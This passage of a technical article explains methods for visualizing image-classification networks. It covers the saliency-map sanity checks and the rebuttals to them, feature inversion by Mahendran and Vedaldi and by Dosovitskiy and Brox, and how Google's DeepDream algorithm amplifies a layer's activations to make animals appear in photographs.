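The deconvnet also gives noise in this network, because it includes inactive filters. With max pooling, it recovers the photograph imperfectly. This works because the largest value in a neighbourhood nearly always belongs to an active unit, so the switches indicate which units were active. In a trained network, the filters pass some patches and suppress others, so the picture is a partial copy of the photograph. According to Nie and colleagues, this filtering is largely the same for every class.

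Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the idea into two tests for any such method. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, block by block from the top down, and compared the pictures before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could only memorize them. A picture meant to explain what a network has learned should change in both cases.

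The gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation's pictures did not change in the first test, even when the whole network was random, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the image in the second. Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet. They did show that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to those of some saliency methods. A viewer who expects a bird to matter may therefore mistake the bird's outline for an explanation.

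### The defences

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of photographs. Most ImageNet pictures show one centred object, so a correct map for the trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight that object. They built a task in which each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for a random one. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect learned weights, at least when the network must ignore part of the image. The evidence is a set of example pictures judged by eye, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that such tests may be so easy to pass that they don't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

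Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the test itself. A map of random noise would get an excellent score, because two such maps never resemble each other, so the test favours noisy methods like the gradient. Randomizing only the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and if those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay dark in any accurate map. This second point can't explain why the pictures remain when every layer is random.

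Their most important evidence comes from a different kind of test, in which they blurred the parts of a photograph that each method marked as important and recorded the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation identified influential regions substantially better than the gradient did, although it had failed the randomization test.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose an explanation that fits both results. They extend the proof of Nie and colleagues to a family of methods that alter the backpropagation rule, and argue that the resulting pictures show which information from the input the network uses rather than a score for each pixel. The pictures look clear because they resemble the photograph, which they do even when the network's weights are random. On this reading, guided backpropagation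 can help locate the information that passes through the network, but it explains poorly why the network chose one class over another.

### Gradient saliency in 2025 and 2026

The saliency map of 2013 is still in use, mostly as a baseline. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 methods, calls it "the foundational approach", and *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares new methods with the original formula, including the maximum over colour channels. It still passes the randomization test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), its maps from before and after randomizing a network's last three layers had similarity scores between 0.19 and 0.42, while one newer method scored close to 1.

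The usual complaint about saliency maps is that they are noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches them first and then Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient to weight the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and adds them up to produce a coarse heat map that is usually more specific to the class. Grad-CAM also passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be useless in practice.

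Other criticisms apply to nearly all methods that assign importance to pixels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several, including that tiny changes to an image can alter a gradient-based map without altering the prediction. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that the maps tend to highlight whatever stands out in an image, whether or not it is informative. Brain lesions often stand out in a scan, so a map may highlight one only because it stands out, and the paper calls for re-examining apparent successes of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends such maps for triage, debugging and a first audit. It considers them insufficient for explaining a network's internal computation, because they mark influential pixels without showing how the layers represent and use them.

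## Pictures from a whole layer: inversion and DeepDream

Class images, deconvnet projections and saliency maps usually visualize a single unit or class score. But a photograph activates thousands of units in a layer, and two other techniques make a picture from all of them. Inversion tries to reconstruct the photograph from these activations, which shows how much of the photograph the layer preserves. DeepDream starts from the photograph and changes it to strengthen the activations it already produces.

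### Inversion

Mahendran and Vedaldi run a photograph x₀ through the network, keep only its code Φ(x₀), and look for an image x with nearly the same code. Starting from random noise, they use gradient descent to minimize

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λ Σ|xᵢ|⁶ + μ V(x)

The first term measures how far apart the two codes are. The other two are image priors, and λ and μ set their strength. The sixth power keeps pixel values in a normal range, because doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64. V is the total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

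V(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2)

Here i is the row of a pixel and j its column. The usual exponent is β = 1, but it produced reconstructions with isolated bright and dark spikes. Pooling and large strides leave many pixels almost unconstrained by the code, and with β = 1, changing a single pixel sharply is often the way to match the code with the lowest penalty.

If one pixel in a black image must have the value 1, this spike has a total variation of 3.41 with β = 1. Softening it by raising its four neighbours to 0.25 increases the total to 4.70, so the search keeps the spike as it is. With β = 2, the same softening reduces the total from 4 to 3. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore chose β = 2, which removes the spikes but also washes out the image because it penalizes real edges more heavily. Exponents below 1 match the statistics of natural photographs better,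 but they make the spikes worse.

The search uses no switches or other records from the photograph, so everything in the picture comes from the code, the priors or the random start.

### What the layers of AlexNet keep

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 20 successive stages of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 validation photographs, counting each convolution, rectification, pooling and normalization as a separate stage. They measured the distance between a photograph's code and its reconstruction's code as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of different photographs. At the settings they chose, the error was below 20% for 16 of the 20 stages, and ranged from 8.5% at the class scores to 25.7% at the fifth convolution. The error for HOG, an older, hand-designed description of an image's edges, was 28%, higher than at any stage of the network, though one might expect a deep network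 to be much harder to invert.

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look like the original photograph but get blurrier towards the top. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers show parts similar to those in the photograph, but rearranged. From the highest layers, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph shows several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, in different places and sizes. The codes of these pictures are nearly the same as the code of the original, so position and number make little difference to the top layers. The codes also preserve features of an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the 1,000 categories.

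A reconstructed picture can closely match the original's code and still look wrong. With a total-variation penalty one hundredth as strong, the error at the class scores fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report that weakening this prior considerably produced images that barely resembled natural ones.

In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the priors help people understand the reconstructions. Thirteen participants saw two reconstructions made with priors of different strengths and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. Some prior was always better than none, and a strong one was clearly best for the deepest layers. The network also put most reconstructions in the same class as the original photograph, usually more than 80% when the prior's strength suited the layer.

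### Training a second network to invert the first

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a second network. They trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their codes, minimizing the squared error in the pixels rather than in the code. Training is slow, but afterwards a reconstruction takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method.

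The two methods give different pictures because many images share the same code. Suppose that, given the code, a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25, so the trained network outputs grey. In general it outputs the average of all the photographs that could have produced the code, so the picture is blurry where the code doesn't determine the details. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search finds one sharp image that fits the code, and starting the search from a different point gives a different image.

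Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and approximate positions of objects from AlexNet's top layers, even from the class probabilities, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same layers lose both. But Dosovitskiy and Brox's network had also learned what photographs usually look like. It often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly even when given HOG codes computed from grey images, which contain no colour. A correct colour in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the code contains it. Positions are harder to guess from general knowledge, so the recovered positions suggest that the top layers keep more of the layout than the scattered flamingos in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions imply.

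Dosovitskiy and Brox also let AlexNet's weights change during training, so that the two networks learned to reconstruct photographs together. Reconstructions from high layers became much better, and the researchers used the improvement to estimate how much information AlexNet loses because it is trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

### Google's two results

Alexander Mordvintsev was an engineer at Google in Zurich who worked on filters for search results. Arthur I. Miller, in an article adapted from his book *The Artist in the Machine*, writes that Mordvintsev followed papers by a team at Oxford, where Mahendran and Vedaldi worked. Bailey (2019) reports in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* that Mordvintsev told an interviewer he had been trying to use a network to add detail to low-resolution images. In May 2015 the network did add details,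 but, he said, "not the ones I expected".

The June post by Mordvintsev and colleagues contains two experiments. The first is activation maximization from noise, which worked poorly for "banana" until they added a prior that neighbouring pixels should be correlated. Their images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, and they suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without one. If so, the images revealed a flaw in what the network had learned, though they did not report testing the network on photographs of dumbbells alone.

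The second experiment used the same technique as the released code, which starts from a photograph and has no target class. Amplifying lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, and amplifying higher layers added whole objects, such as birds in a cloudy sky.

### The DeepDream algorithm

The code is a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which mixes explanations with a program the reader can run. It uses GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2015). Dumitru Erhan, who had introduced activation maximization in 2009, co-wrote the paper. GoogLeNet is also called Inception V1, and its design, codenamed Inception, gave "Inceptionism" its name.

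The program makes copies of the photograph at four scales, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. For the notebook's example, a picture of clouds 1,024 pixels wide, the widths are about 373, 522, 731 and 1,024 pixels. It begins with the smallest copy and repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Shift the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, with pixels that leave one edge returning at the opposite one. This is called jitter.
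2. Run the image forward to the chosen layer, by default one about halfway up the network.
3. Send a signal equal to the layer's activations back down to the pixels, by ordinary backpropagation.
4. Divide the result by its average magnitude, multiply by 1.5 and add it to the image.
5. Undo the shift and limit the pixels to the range from 0 to 255.

After ten steps, the program subtracts the copy it started from, leaving only the added details. It enlarges these details, adds them to the next, larger copy and starts again. A dog's face that is 100 pixels wide at the smallest scale is about 274 pixels wide in the final picture, where smaller faces from later scales may cover it.

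Step 3 follows from the objective, which is the L2 norm of the layer, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The derivative of

½(a₁² + a₂² + …)

with respect to a₁ is a₁, so the signal sent back to each unit is its own activation. The norm without the square has a gradient in the same direction, and step 4 removes any difference in length. Step 4 also gives every layer and photograph the same average change per step, 1.5 brightness levels out of 255.

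The DeepDream notebook has no total-variation penalty. The image stays coherent because the process starts from a photograph and runs for only a few steps, and jitter, which shifts the image randomly, partly serves as a prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter in 2016 and credit Google with the idea. They explain that the early layers sample the image coarsely, so neighbouring pixels receive uneven gradients, and that random shifts even these out. In their experiments, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

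### How the feedback works

A unit with an activation of 3 contributes to the image gradient with three times the weight of a unit at 1, and an inactive unit contributes nothing. When two units pull the same pixel in opposite directions, the stronger one wins. Let x be the change in the brightness of one pixel, and let two units have the activations

a₁ = max(0, 3 + x) and a₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

The activations start at 3 and 1. The gradient is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, so the pixel gets brighter. With a step size of 0.1 and without the normalization, the activations become 3.2 and 0.8. The gradient is now 2.4, and the next step gives 3.44 and 0.56. After four steps the second unit is at zero and no longer has any influence.

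Maximizing the plain sum a₁ + a₂ would have done nothing, because the sum stays at 4 as long as both units are active. Squaring the activations favours the stronger unit. The programmer of *cnn-vis*, an open-source imitation based on the blog post, came to a similar conclusion without knowing Google's formula. *cnn-vis* maximizes the sum of the absolute values and the squares (with a cap on large ones), and according to its documentation, any function that grows faster than linearly should work.

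A bird can appear in a cloud if part of the cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds. The first step makes that part look a little more like a bird, so those units respond more strongly and the next step gives them more weight.

### DeepDream and its precursors

Most of the earlier methods can be described by the signal they send back from a layer and what they do with the result. In the table, x₀ is the original photograph and x is the current image.

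| Method | Starting image | Signal sent back | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization | Noise or a blank image | 1 for one unit, 0 for the rest | Added to the image, many times |
| Inversion | Noise | Φ(x₀) − Φ(x) | Added to the image, many times |
| Saliency map | Photograph | 1 for one class score | Displayed once, without its sign |
| Deconvnet | Photograph | One activation, 0 for the rest | Displayed once, with a different rule at the rectification |
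| DeepDream | Photograph | Φ(x) | Added to the image, 40 times |

In activation maximization, the researcher chooses which unit to maximize. DeepDream instead amplifies many units at once, weighting each by how strongly the photograph activates it. Inversion adjusts an image until its code, meaning the layer's activations, matches the photograph's, so its signal would be zero if it started from the photograph itself. DeepDream does start from the photograph, but it uses the whole code as its signal and keeps enlarging that code. Unlike DeepDream, saliency maps and deconvnet projections leave the photograph unchanged.

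The *cnn-vis* documentation lists three things that Inceptionism added to this line of research: amplifying a whole layer, working at several scales, and starting from an image of the user's choice. It includes the comment "I'm not sure how much scientific value this has" about the last one.

Mahendran and Vedaldi brought inversion, activation maximization and the DeepDream case into one framework in 2016. They called the DeepDream case caricaturization, because it exaggerates what a layer detects in a photograph, and they traced a first version of it to the 2013 work on class images and saliency maps. For both activation maximization and caricaturization they maximize the inner product

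⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩

which multiplies each activation by a weight from Φ₀ and adds up the products. If Φ₀ is 1 for one unit and 0 elsewhere, this is activation maximization. For a caricature, they set Φ₀ = max(0, Φ(x₀)) and start from x₀. Their caricatures of a red fox have stronger colours in the lowest layers, round shapes in the fourth convolutional layer and fox heads in the fifth. The fully connected layers add several fox heads to the background.

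The caricature method computes Φ₀ once, from the original photograph, while Google's notebook uses the current activations at every step. A unit that is inactive in the photograph therefore has no weight in a caricature at any step. In DeepDream, an early change to the image can activate that unit, and later steps amplify its activation. This lets DeepDream drift away from the photograph, especially when a user repeatedly enlarges the result slightly and feeds it back in. According to the notebook, the original image eventually becomes irrelevant, and random noise would work as well.

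### Why animals appear

Mordvintsev and colleagues explained that the network tended to interpret shapes as animals because it had learned mostly from pictures of animals. Dogs are especially common because about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Mordvintsev told Bailey that the designers had included the breeds to test fine distinctions, and that a network trained on ImageNet uses much of its capacity on them. It needs many units for muzzles, ears and fur to tell so many breeds apart. One of his first pictures, made from an image of a cat, showed the cat with dog-like features and extra pairs of eyes on its head and haunches.

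There is good evidence for this explanation. Google also ran the procedure with a network that had the same architecture, GoogLeNet, but was trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes from MIT. The resulting pictures tend to show buildings and landscapes. The original picture also matters. In the post's examples, towers and pagodas fill the horizon, and birds and insects appear among leaves.

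### What the pictures can and cannot show

DeepDream gives a rough idea of the complexity of the patterns a layer responds to, and of what was common in the training data. It can't show that a network would have classified a cloud as a bird. Even a weak activation can grow into a detailed bird if no stronger unit competes for the same pixels, and the finished picture doesn't show how weak the activation was at the start.

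The picture also does not show which units produced it, because it adds up the effects of a whole layer. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe DeepDream as showing what is "interesting to the network" and contrast it with their later work on individual neurons.

The absence of a pattern from the images does not show that the network cannot produce it, either. In a later version of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the user can supply a second picture as a guide. For each position in the image, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations match best and sends those activations back through the network as the signal. The example uses a photograph of flowers to change the style of the details that the same network adds to the same clouds. The default objective favours dogs, but the network can produce much else. Three years later, Mordvintsev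 told Bailey that by being more selective he had found "a beautiful universe of patterns" in the network he had started with.
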